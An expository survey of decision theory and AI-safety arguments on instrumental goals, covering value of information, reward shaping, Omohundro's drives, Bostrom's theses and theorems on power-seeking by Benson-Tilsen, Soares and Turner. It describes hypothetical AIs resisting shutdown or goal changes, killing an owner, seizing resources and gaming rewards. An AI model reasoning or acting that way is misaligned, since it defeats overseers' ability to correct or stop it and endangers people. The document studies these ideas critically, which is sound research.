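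Suppose a company is deciding whether to drill for oil. Drilling brings a net gain of 60 if there is oil, which has probability 0.3, and a loss of 40 if there is not. Doing nothing brings 0. With these figures as utilities, drilling has an expected utility of 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10, so the company should not drill. If it could learn for certain whether there was oil, it would drill only when there was, and its expected utility would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 0 = 18. Perfect information is therefore worth 18, and no survey of the ground can be worth more.

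Real surveys are sometimes wrong. Suppose a survey gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if there is oil and 0.2 if there isn't. Each cell below shows how much one result contributes to an option's expected utility. For drilling after a positive result, that is 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 40 = 8.8.

| Option | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 8.8 | −18.8 | −10 |
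| Don't drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that decides before the survey must choose a row, and the better row gives 0. A company that waits for the survey can choose the better cell in each column, which gives 8.8 + 0 = 8.8. The survey is therefore worth 8.8, so the company should buy it at a price of 5 but not at a price of 10.

The table also contains the main step in a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Let f(j, k) be the cell for option j and result k. Then

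Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Free information never lowers expected utility, because an agent that has seen the result of an observation can still choose whatever it would have chosen without it. Seeing the result also lets the agent choose the best option for each possible result instead of one option for all of them, so the information raises expected utility unless a single option is best whatever the result.

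Information can change an agent's beliefs and still be worthless to it. Suppose a cheaper survey is right only 60% of the time. A positive result raises the probability of oil from 0.3 to about 0.39, but drilling pays only if the probability is above 0.4. The company would not drill after either result, so the survey is worth nothing.

Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. A bettor might estimate a horse's chances from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why prefer the one based on more evidence? Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to bet better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces several forerunners of this result. Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, the Polish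 logician Janina Hosiasson gave a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

The theorem holds only if making the observation does not change the facts on which success depends. If the landowner sees the survey team arrive and doubles the price of the lease, the survey is not free even if the team charges nothing. The agent must also revise its probabilities correctly and then choose well, which Ulysses could not count on doing after hearing the sirens. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. There is a 14% chance that the better survey comes out positive when there is no oil, in which case the company loses 40 that it would have kept without the survey.

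### The value of control

The drilling company would gain even more if it could decide whether there was oil. It would make sure that there was, drill, and gain 60 instead of the 0 it gets from leaving the site alone, so control over the oil is worth 60. Perfect information is worth only 18 because the company can use it to avoid drilling dry ground but not to put oil there.

Partial control can be worth much less. If the company could raise the probability of oil to 0.5, perhaps by moving to another site, drilling would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Raising it only to 0.39 would be worth nothing, since drilling would still have a negative expected utility.

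A company would gain from being able to put oil in the ground, but it can't do so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about chess. A chess program would gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if none of its moves could make that happen. A high value of control shows that an agent would benefit from being able to set something. To predict that the agent will try, we also need to know that it has some way to do so and that, as with the robot's detour to the charger, the benefits of trying outweigh the drawbacks.

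### Bonuses for subgoals

In the key example, a programmer who knew the values could give them to the agent. More often a program has to learn them by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a long chain of steps, the program may go a long time before first receiving it. Programmers therefore add rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice called reward shaping.

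Rewarding progress towards a goal can go badly wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an attempt to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. As Klassen recounts, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward during the part of each lap when it was heading towards the goal.

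The key example shows how large a bonus has to be to do this. Suppose that the programmer adds a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key, and that the agent can put the key down and pick it up again. Going straight to the goal is now worth 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. Picking up the key and putting it down for ever brings a bonus every second step, which is worth

0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

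so the best policy is never to open the door. The switch comes at a bonus of 0.19. With a smaller one, the agent still goes to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that is safe at any size. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

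F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0.5 when the agent is holding the key and 0 otherwise, picking up the key adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and putting it down adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The loss comes one step later, so from the start it is discounted to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which cancels the gain. The agent also loses the bonus when it opens the door, because it leaves the state with a potential of 0.5. From the start, going to the goal is worth 0.81, the same as with no bonus, and repeatedly picking up and putting down the key is worth nothing.

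The cancelling works for any policy in any MDP. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) is left. Without discounting, this also requires the process to end in a state with a potential of 0. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This resembles adding a constant to every utility, except that the constant can differ between starting states. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because learning programs rarely find the exact best policy.

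Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. A plain bonus of 0.1 for the key does no harm in the example, but the programmer has to know the environment to be sure of that. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every change to the rewards that leaves a given task's optimal policies unchanged.

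A good potential estimates how valuable each state is as a step towards the goal. For a task in which the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a finish, Ng and colleagues used a potential that rises by a fixed amount with each flag. The ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the key example, it makes the reward plus bonus 0 for every correct step, while putting down the key gives an immediate total of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent could then choose correctly by looking only one step ahead, but a programmer who already knew the optimal value function would not need to train the agent.

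Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why these bonuses are safe. Many learning programs store an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much total reward will follow from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect on learning as leaving the rewards alone and starting the program with higher or lower estimates. The bonus therefore works like advice about which states are useful, which experience can correct. A plain bonus for the key instead makes picking up the key one of the agent's final goals, even though the programmer meant it as a means, so the agent has no reason to stop once the key has served its purpose.

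### Knowing the goal and the environment

Each of these calculations requires both a utility function and a model of the environment. According to Everitt and colleagues, the two together give an agent its secondary objectives. The key is worthless if the door is already open, even though the reward behind it is still 1. It is also worthless if the reward lies on the near side of the door, even though the lock still works. An observer therefore needs to know both the reward and the building to calculate what the key is worth to the agent.

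Inferring goals from behaviour is harder than predicting behaviour from goals, as it was with the robot that always took the main road. An agent that fetches the key and goes straight to the goal may get only the reward there, or it may also get a plain bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key. Jamming the door would distinguish the two cases, because an agent with the plain bonus would keep picking up the key and putting it down, while the other would have no reason to touch it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* discusses a finding that fits this, that observing behaviour in several tasks leaves less doubt about the rewards behind it. But no change to the building would reveal a potential-based bonus, because for a given discount factor it leaves the best policies the same in every environment.

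## Predicting an agent's drives from its utility function, 2007–2014

In 2007 the computer scientist Omohundro, who called instrumental goals "drives", began to argue that some means are useful to a machine almost regardless of its reward. Whatever a machine is for, it probably needs energy, and it probably achieves less once it stops running. An observer who doesn't know a capable machine's final goal might therefore still predict that it will seek energy and protect its own operation.

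Omohundro's standard example was a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he warned that such a robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Its utility is the number of games it wins, so its utility function has no terms for electricity, money or people.

### Why the robot would maximise expected utility

The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern give a utility function only to agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. An AI system built from neural networks, theorem provers or something else may not satisfy them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, conceded this but argued that breaking the axioms leaves a system worse off. A system with a goal can usually do better by improving itself, because one improvement makes all its later actions more effective. While looking for improvements, it will find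 places where it uses up resources and gains nothing by its own standards, which Omohundro called vulnerabilities. Once it has removed them all, it behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

Circular preferences are the simplest vulnerability. An agent might prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If it keeps driving to the city it prefers, it will end up where it started with less fuel. Inconsistent beliefs cause similar losses. An agent that gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It loses 20p whatever the weather, because it spends £1.20 on two tickets that together pay £1.

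Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals meet. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. A machine that could inspect and rewrite its own design could fix weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, so he expected the theory to describe AI systems better than it describes people.

The argument requires that the machine can make these repairs and that they are worth the resources they take. Omohundro accepted that some might not be. Bostrom added that an agent loses little by having incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers or if it refuses all bets, and it avoids the effort of correcting them. So the argument gives a reason to expect a self-improving system to remove its harmful inconsistencies, but the theorem applies exactly only if the system removes all of them.

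### The chess robot's drives

*Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) described a drive as a natural pressure on all such systems that a designer can counteract by choosing the utility function carefully. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) listed four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity (the search for new ways to gain utility). Omohundro's later accounts divide them more finely, and each depends on particular facts about the robot and its surroundings.

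Suppose the robot plays ten games a day, wins half of them and has 100 days left. It expects 500 wins. If it spends ten days rewriting its program and then wins 60% of its games, it expects 90 × 6 = 540, so it should improve itself. With only 50 days left, the rewrite would give it 40 × 6 = 240 wins instead of 250, so it should keep playing. Self-improvement is worthwhile only if enough time remains to make up for the games missed during the rewrite, which in this example means more than 60 days.

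Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by denying the robot access to its own code, because the robot could build a better second machine or run improved code on top of the old program. These workarounds also have drawbacks, so the robot would use them only if the extra wins were worth it.

A robot that rewrites itself also has a reason to find out exactly what its goal is. Its programmers may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm, where a careless change could alter it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that the robot would therefore represent its utility function explicitly, so that its future versions could change themselves to serve the same goal. This reason is weaker for a robot that will never change, or whose goal is already safe from accidental edits.

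Having identified its utility function, the robot has a reason to protect it. Suppose that its owner wants to make it spend half its time on checkers. It would then expect only 250 wins at chess, and its present utility function gives no credit for checkers. The robot should resist, provided that it foresees the effect of the change and judges that effect by the goal it has now. (Later critics questioned whether the argument works even for ordinary goals.)

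Omohundro allowed three exceptions in the talk. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment its stored utility function equals zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent does better to delete parts it never expects to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals so they leave it alone. He thought the self-referring case obscure and the storage case unlikely, and credited the revenge case to Carl Shulman.

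*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added cases in which refusing a new goal would be worse than accepting it. A defeated military system might accept changes that keep some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction. Similarly, if the chess robot's owner will scrap it with probability 0.8 unless it takes up checkers, refusing gives an expected 0.2 × 500 = 100 wins and accepting gives 250. The robot should accept whenever the chance of being scrapped for refusing is above one half.

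The robot could also get a high score without playing. A memory register probably counts its wins. If its utility is the number in that register, its best plan is to increase the number directly, much as laboratory rats gave up food to press a lever wired to their pleasure centres. Changing the register achieves nothing if its utility is instead the number of games it actually wins. So Omohundro's prediction that the robot will avoid counterfeit utility assumes that its goal refers to the world outside it, and a designer could easily, by mistake, write a goal that refers to the register.

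A chess-playing robot has a reason to protect itself because it can't win games without power. This applies only if the robot's model of the world includes that fact. A program that models only the chessboard doesn't represent its plug or the person reaching for it. The robot's future wins must also depend on that particular machine. Losing one machine is less serious if there are copies, though Omohundro expected each copy still to protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

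He went on to argue that if someone kept trying to unplug the robot, it would become a killer, because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. Without that penalty, the robot does not count the victim's death against a plan, but it will kill only if killing is the best plan. Suppose an attack on its owner would succeed with probability 0.7 and otherwise lead to the robot's destruction, making the attack worth an expected 350 wins. If a cooperative robot has a 0.9 chance of staying in use, cooperating is worth 450, so the robot does not attack. If the owner is certain to unplug it, cooperating is worth nothing and the attack is the better plan.

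Resource acquisition has the broadest basis of all the drives. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work. An agent can usually leave extra resources unused, so being given them should not make it worse off, just as being given information doesn't. The robot that wanted its parcel to arrive late was worse off with a full battery only because it could not leave the charge unused. The chess robot could use more computing power to search for better moves, and money to buy books and hire tutors. Omohundro concluded that it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks. To counter this, he suggested goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expected some pressure to acquire resources to remain.

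The robot also gains by using what it has more efficiently. If another megabyte of memory would add two wins when used to store openings and one when used to store endgames, the robot should move memory to openings until the gains are equal. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle. The shopper followed the same rule when she divided her money between rice and fish.

### Bostrom's two theses

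Bostrom's orthogonality thesis of 2012 states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. The thesis implies that a machine's goals cannot be predicted from its intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be curious or kind. Bostrom allows for some limits, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also does not cover how easy the possible combinations are to build.

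Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understands the moral facts will want to act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine could be excellent at choosing means and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. Häggström returned to this challenge from moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018).

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant for cases where observers know almost nothing about a machine's final goal. In other cases, they can learn something about its goals from its designers' intentions, or from the human brain it was copied from. According to the thesis, attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The table gives his five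 examples and the main exceptions he lists.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can do more for a goal that lies in the future | Software agents that can copy themselves or switch bodies may not need any particular body |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | A future self with the same goals will work for them | The agent wants others to trust it; others care what its goals are; it has a final goal about its own goals; storage is expensive |
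| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | Good advice is available; learning costs too much; the agent values ignorance or has strategic reasons for it |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more from the same inputs | The agent has no use for it; it costs too much; a final goal or a commitment rules it out; it could make the agent less stable |
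| Resource acquisition | Resources can be turned into computers, defences or whatever else the agent values | The agent lacks cheap ways of collecting or using them; rivals already hold them |

The drive to keep the same goals applies only to final goals, since an agent should change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones. Bostrom considers preserving final goals more fundamental than survival in one respect, because a program can start a copy with the same goals and then delete itself without making those goals much less likely to be achieved.

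Bostrom's strongest claims about technology and resources concern a superintelligent agent without serious rivals. It could send out probes that build copies of themselves from the material they find, so a single launch would eventually bring in the resources of many planets. Even a modest final goal might not restrain it. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using more resources to check that there really are 32.

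How long an agent keeps checking depends on what it loses with each check. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake and each check halves the remaining chance. If success has a utility of 1, the first check is worth 0.005 and the tenth about 0.00001. An agent that loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do never stops. If each check reduces utility by 0.0001, the agent stops after six. Bostrom says explicitly that endless checking requires checking to have no relevant downside.

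As with the parcel robot's battery, something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing, and Bostrom's wording of the thesis passes over this gap. The exceptions in the table cover many such cases, but the thesis itself doesn't say how common they are. (The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later analysed the inference formally.)

### A test by counting goals

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference website, states the thesis in a way that closes part of this gap. It begins with a class X of policies, such as all those in which the agent gathers more resources. For each utility function Uₖ in a large collection, it asks for the policy with the highest expected utility:

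πₖ = argmax E[Uₖ | π], taken over all policies π

The article builds its collection of utility functions from all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language. It treats each program as a rule that turns a description of an outcome into a number, and discards those that are impractical to compute or optimise. X is instrumentally convergent if πₖ falls in X for at least 90% of these utility functions, a threshold the article describes as arbitrary.

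This test concerns what the agent would do. For someone who wants to get to San Francisco, buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than staying at home, but they shouldn't buy it when another seller charges $400. Similarly, a policy of visiting the charger passes only if no policy that skips the charger does better. A broad class such as "acquire resources" is more likely to pass than a narrow one such as "mine with pickaxes", because any better way of acquiring resources is still in the broad class. But an observer who knows only that a machine will acquire resources somehow can predict little about what it will do next.

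### Trade, theft and human beings

Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall were among the early critics who objected that trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. A chess robot could earn money by giving lessons, and people who trusted it might repair it. If usefulness for many goals is enough to predict theft, it should also be enough to predict honest trade.

In 2013 Omohundro listed trade, along with manipulation, theft, domination and murder, as a way of getting resources that belong to others. He had suggested in 2007 that secure property rights would help such systems protect themselves. A weaker system might also give a stronger one a reason to trade by scrambling its store of energy with a key that only it held, which it would discard if attacked. The stronger system could then gain by trading but not by conquest.

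Which course an agent prefers depends on its chances. Suppose that trade brings it 30 units of some resource. It could instead try to seize 100 units, with probability p of success and a cost of c units. Seizure is better when

100p − c > 30

An agent with a 50% chance of success and a cost of 40 expects only 10 units from seizure, so it trades. If it grows stronger and its chance of success rises to 95% while its cost falls to 5, it expects 90 units and has a reason to seize instead.

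Bostrom and Arbital rely on this switch in their replies. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, but Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying them. Arbital's example is an unopposed superintelligence that could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by expanding as fast as possible, with no apparent way to make as many while respecting property rights. On those assumptions, trade is better than doing nothing but fails the test because it is not the best policy.

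The reply works for an agent that can take things easily and safely, but is much less persuasive for one that lives among equals or depends on people for electricity and repairs. Bostrom says that competition between powerful agents complicates his examples in ways that nobody yet fully understands. The disagreement is therefore partly about how powerful future machines will be compared with everyone else, which can't be determined from a machine's utility function.

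*AI prediction case study 5* raises a different difficulty by treating humans as possible counterexamples. If an AI system could have any motivation that a human can have, the thesis implies that humans should show the same drives. But people are not expected utility maximisers, and few work at becoming more rational. The study concludes that the thesis needs more assumptions to apply to AIs in general.

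Omohundro had part of an answer in 2007, when he pointed out that people, unlike a self-improving machine, cannot redesign themselves at will. Human behaviour is therefore weaker evidence against his claim about self-improving agents than against a claim about all intelligent agents. For the same reason, humans, the best-known example of general intelligence, offer little direct support for his prediction.

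### Which goals are "most goals"?

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom defined the range of goals that their predictions cover. Omohundro wrote of "almost all goals" and Bostrom of "a wide range", and both relied on examples such as chess, paperclips and the digits of pi. These are goals that people can think of and describe briefly, so they may not be typical of all possible goals.

Arbital's collection of programs is more definite, but the result depends heavily on how the programs are counted. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so before any are discarded, half of those between 20 and 1,000 bits are exactly 1,000 bits long, and 99.9% are longer than 990. Goals that take only 100 bits to write are a tiny minority. But if the language ignores unused text at the end of a program, every 100-bit goal appears in 2⁹⁰⁰ padded versions of full length, while a 200-bit goal appears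 in only 2⁸⁰⁰, so each short goal counts for far more than each long one. A class of policies could therefore pass the 90% test in one language and fail it in another.

A high percentage also would not show how likely anyone is to build a machine with a particular goal, because engineers don't choose utility functions at random. Arbital's claim is explicitly about the space of possible agents rather than what will happen in a laboratory.

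The percentage on Arbital is also a matter of judgement. The test is whether at least 90% of the best policies intuitively seem to fall in the class. A proof would have to specify an environment, a set of goals and a way of weighting them, then derive the share of goals for which the best policy acquires resources or keeps the agent running. Researchers began publishing such theorems in 2015.

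## Theorems on resources and options, 2015–2023

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an environment simple enough for a proof about instrumental goals, and asked when an agent in it would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. They wanted to answer a common reassurance about powerful machines. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, had argued that resources are so abundant that such machines would leave people alone.

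### Regions and resources

The universe in the model consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. A resource can be energy, matter, a machine, or a technique for turning some resources into others.

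After a finite number of steps the agent stops. Its utility depends only on the final states s₁ to sₙ of the n regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses a plan that maximises this total. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so it makes sense to ask what the agent would do in one region for the sake of the others.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
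| Indifference to a region | The region adds the same utility whatever state it ends in |
| Null action | An action that brings in no resources beyond those the agent put in |
| Cheap lunch | A plan for one region in which every action returns at least what the agent put in, and at least one action brings in something new |
| Free lunch | A cheap lunch that needs no resources |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Their definition requires every action to return its inputs in the same step, so the panels qualify only if one step is long enough for them to return that energy.

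Their lemma concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region and has a plan that takes nothing from it. Suppose the region offers a cheap lunch, which returns whatever resources the agent puts in, and the lunch needs only resources the plan leaves idle. Adding the lunch to the plan doesn't change the agent's utility. At each step the agent has at least the resources it would have had otherwise, so it can still take all its actions elsewhere, and it is indifferent to what happens in the region.

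It follows that if the original plan was optimal, there is also an optimal plan that takes resources from the region. This conclusion is weak because the two plans are tied, so an agent that breaks ties by leaving things alone would never touch the region.

The agent must take some of the extra resources if they let it achieve more than it could without them. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips using only its factory, and 130 with fuel from a forest it is indifferent to. If collecting the fuel is a cheap lunch, every optimal plan takes resources from the forest, because no plan that leaves the forest alone yields more than 100.

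Benson-Tilsen and Soares extended this theorem to agents that care a little about the region. If the best and worst states of the forest differ by at most 20 paperclips' worth of utility, the machine still takes resources from it, because 130 is more than 100 + 20. If they differ by 50, the theorem doesn't settle whether the machine takes them, which depends on how much damage it does by collecting fuel.

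The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes at least one non-null action in the region. Gathering fallen branches or doing odd jobs for the forest's inhabitants in return for fuel would be enough. To conclude that the machine strips the forest bare, one must also assume that more fuel is always useful and that force brings in more than trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is plausible for a machine much more powerful than humanity. They point out that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules more. Richer supplies in space wouldn't protect the Earth unless stripping it used more resources than it yielded.

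### The Bit Universe

The worked example is a universe in which each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can "burn" a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and turns the cell into a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

Suppose there are two regions, a factory and a village, with three cells each. The factory starts as 000 and has a weight of 1, and the village starts as 101. The table shows the best result for different weights on the village, ignoring the order of the factory's cells.

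| Weight of the village | Factory at the end | Village at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 0.4 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 0.6 | 11X | 1X1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1XX | 111 | 7 |

If an agent indifferent to the village had to leave it alone, it could burn one factory cell to improve another, for a utility of 1. Burning the village gives it a utility of 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that in the Bit Universe, if the other regions start with at least as many 0s as there are cells in one region, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in a region with a weight of zero.

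Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the case of indifference unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He adds that the designers choose the weights, so they could give a high one to the region where people live. Resources would then flow into that region, as in the last row of the table.

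But the last row also shows why a high weight might not be enough. If the villagers want their village to stay as 101, none of the four results satisfies them. The agent counts 1s, so giving the village more weight makes the agent fill it with 1s more thoroughly. A high weight helps only if the agent values the same things in the region as the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a mismatch, because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad replies that their theorems don't support that expectation, and he is right, since the model contains nothing about how designers choose goals. The model can still be used to answer Tipler's argument, because it shows that abundance elsewhere doesn't by itself protect a region from an indifferent agent.

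The theorems also assume that nothing happens by chance, that activity in one place has no side effects elsewhere, and that the agent knows exactly what each action will do and always finds the best plan. The agent is not part of the universe it acts on, so modelling its destruction requires adding a special state after which its actions have no effect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their theorems also start from a particular utility function, so they don't show what share of all goals would lead an agent to take resources.

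### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that reached its conference version in 2021, addressed the question of shares. They used MDPs with a finite number of states, and attached the rewards to the states themselves. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they averaged the optimal value function over many reward functions, with two adjustments, and called the result POWER:

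POWER(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there for ever and collects the same reward at every step, so the state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If an agent at a junction can move to either of two states and remain there, it picks the one with the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the junction has a POWER of 2/3. With n such states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

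These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If every goal rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the greatest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that didn't require choosing one distribution. They took a reward function and considered all its permutations, which are the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. They defined an action as optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another action, if at least as many permutations of every reward function favour the first action as favour the second. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. They applied the same definition to POWER and to distributions over reward functions.

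Two of their theorems hold for every discount factor. Both compare the agent's possible futures. A future here is a count of the agent's visits to each state, with later visits discounted.

- If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, after some states swap places, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of rewards.
- If the futures that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, the first action is optimal at least as often, for most distributions. This requires that the agent can't reach the states involved by any third action.

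### A junction and an off switch

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go to a junction, from which it can move to state A or state B and stay there. It wants the highest long-run average reward, so the single step at the junction makes no difference. The rewards for shutdown, A and B are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties and each is equally likely to be the highest. Going to the junction is optimal unless shutdown has the highest reward, which gives it a 2/3 probability of being optimal. If the junction leads to n states where the agent can stay, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 states.

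Counting permutations gives the same answer. If the rewards of A, B and shutdown are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. The general proof pairs up reward functions. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns any reward function that makes shutdown best into one that makes A best. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours the junction, so shutdown can never be best for a majority. The functions that make B best are left unpaired and also favour the junction, so more functions favour the junction than favour shutdown.

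Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for average reward. If an agent can choose among several lasting states, then for any one of them, most reward functions lead the agent to end up in a different one. A robot is therefore unlikely to stay forever in one given spot in a room, though it may cross that spot on the way to another. It can't pass through shutdown on the way to anything else, so most reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to be caught by a ghost can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes by turning away. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

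The choice of average reward matters here. With a discount factor γ below 1, the reward at the junction also counts, and the path to shutdown has no corresponding intermediate state. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the junction is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6. This probability is 0.65 when γ is 0.9 and falls towards 1/2 as γ approaches 0.

An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal. In one example, an agent chooses between a state that gives access to three lasting states and a state that gives access to only two of them. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But with probability 2/3, the best lasting state can be reached from both, and the route through the state with more POWER is longer. The action that leads to more POWER is therefore optimal with probability 1/3. The parcel robot faced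 the same problem when the detour to the charger lost more utility than a full battery would gain.

Turner and colleagues noted limits on applying their results to real machines. In most real tasks an agent can't observe everything, and trained systems rarely behave optimally. Their definition of "most" counts every permutation of a reward function equally, although designers try to write good reward functions and so make some permutations more likely than others. They conjectured that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but said their results don't prove that superintelligent machines would seek power.

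### Agents that fall short of optimal

Optimality is a demanding requirement because an agent may have an option and never find it. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning number, but it would be odd to say she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also defined a version of POWER that uses the policies an agent would actually follow.

In one illustration, an agent chooses between two rooms. The first leads to two lasting states that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are evenly spread, an optimal agent has more POWER in the second room, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that will never find the hidden states has more in the first, 2/3 against 1/2. Which room gives the agent more control therefore depends on what the agent can work out.

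Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality and asked only whether changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it. The settings can be a utility function but need not be. One of their examples chooses A if its setting is 1 and B if its setting is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Swapping 1 with any of the other numbers changes its choice from A to B, so they call it retargetable from A to B. It chooses B under five of its six settings, although it has no utility function and doesn't compare the options.

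Turner and Tadepalli proved that most settings of a retargetable decision-maker lead to an outcome in the larger of two sets, where the larger set contains rearranged copies of the other. If staying in operation leaves many outcomes open and being destroyed leaves one, most settings lead a retargetable agent to stay in operation. A decision-maker that makes the same choice whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

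Turner and Tadepalli speculated that the theorem covers advanced systems trained by reinforcement learning. If different rewards in training would have given a system different internal goals, the reward function works as a setting, and most reward functions would produce systems that seek power. The theorem doesn't show that training works this way. A training method that produced much the same goals under a wide range of rewards would be more like the decision-maker that always chooses A.

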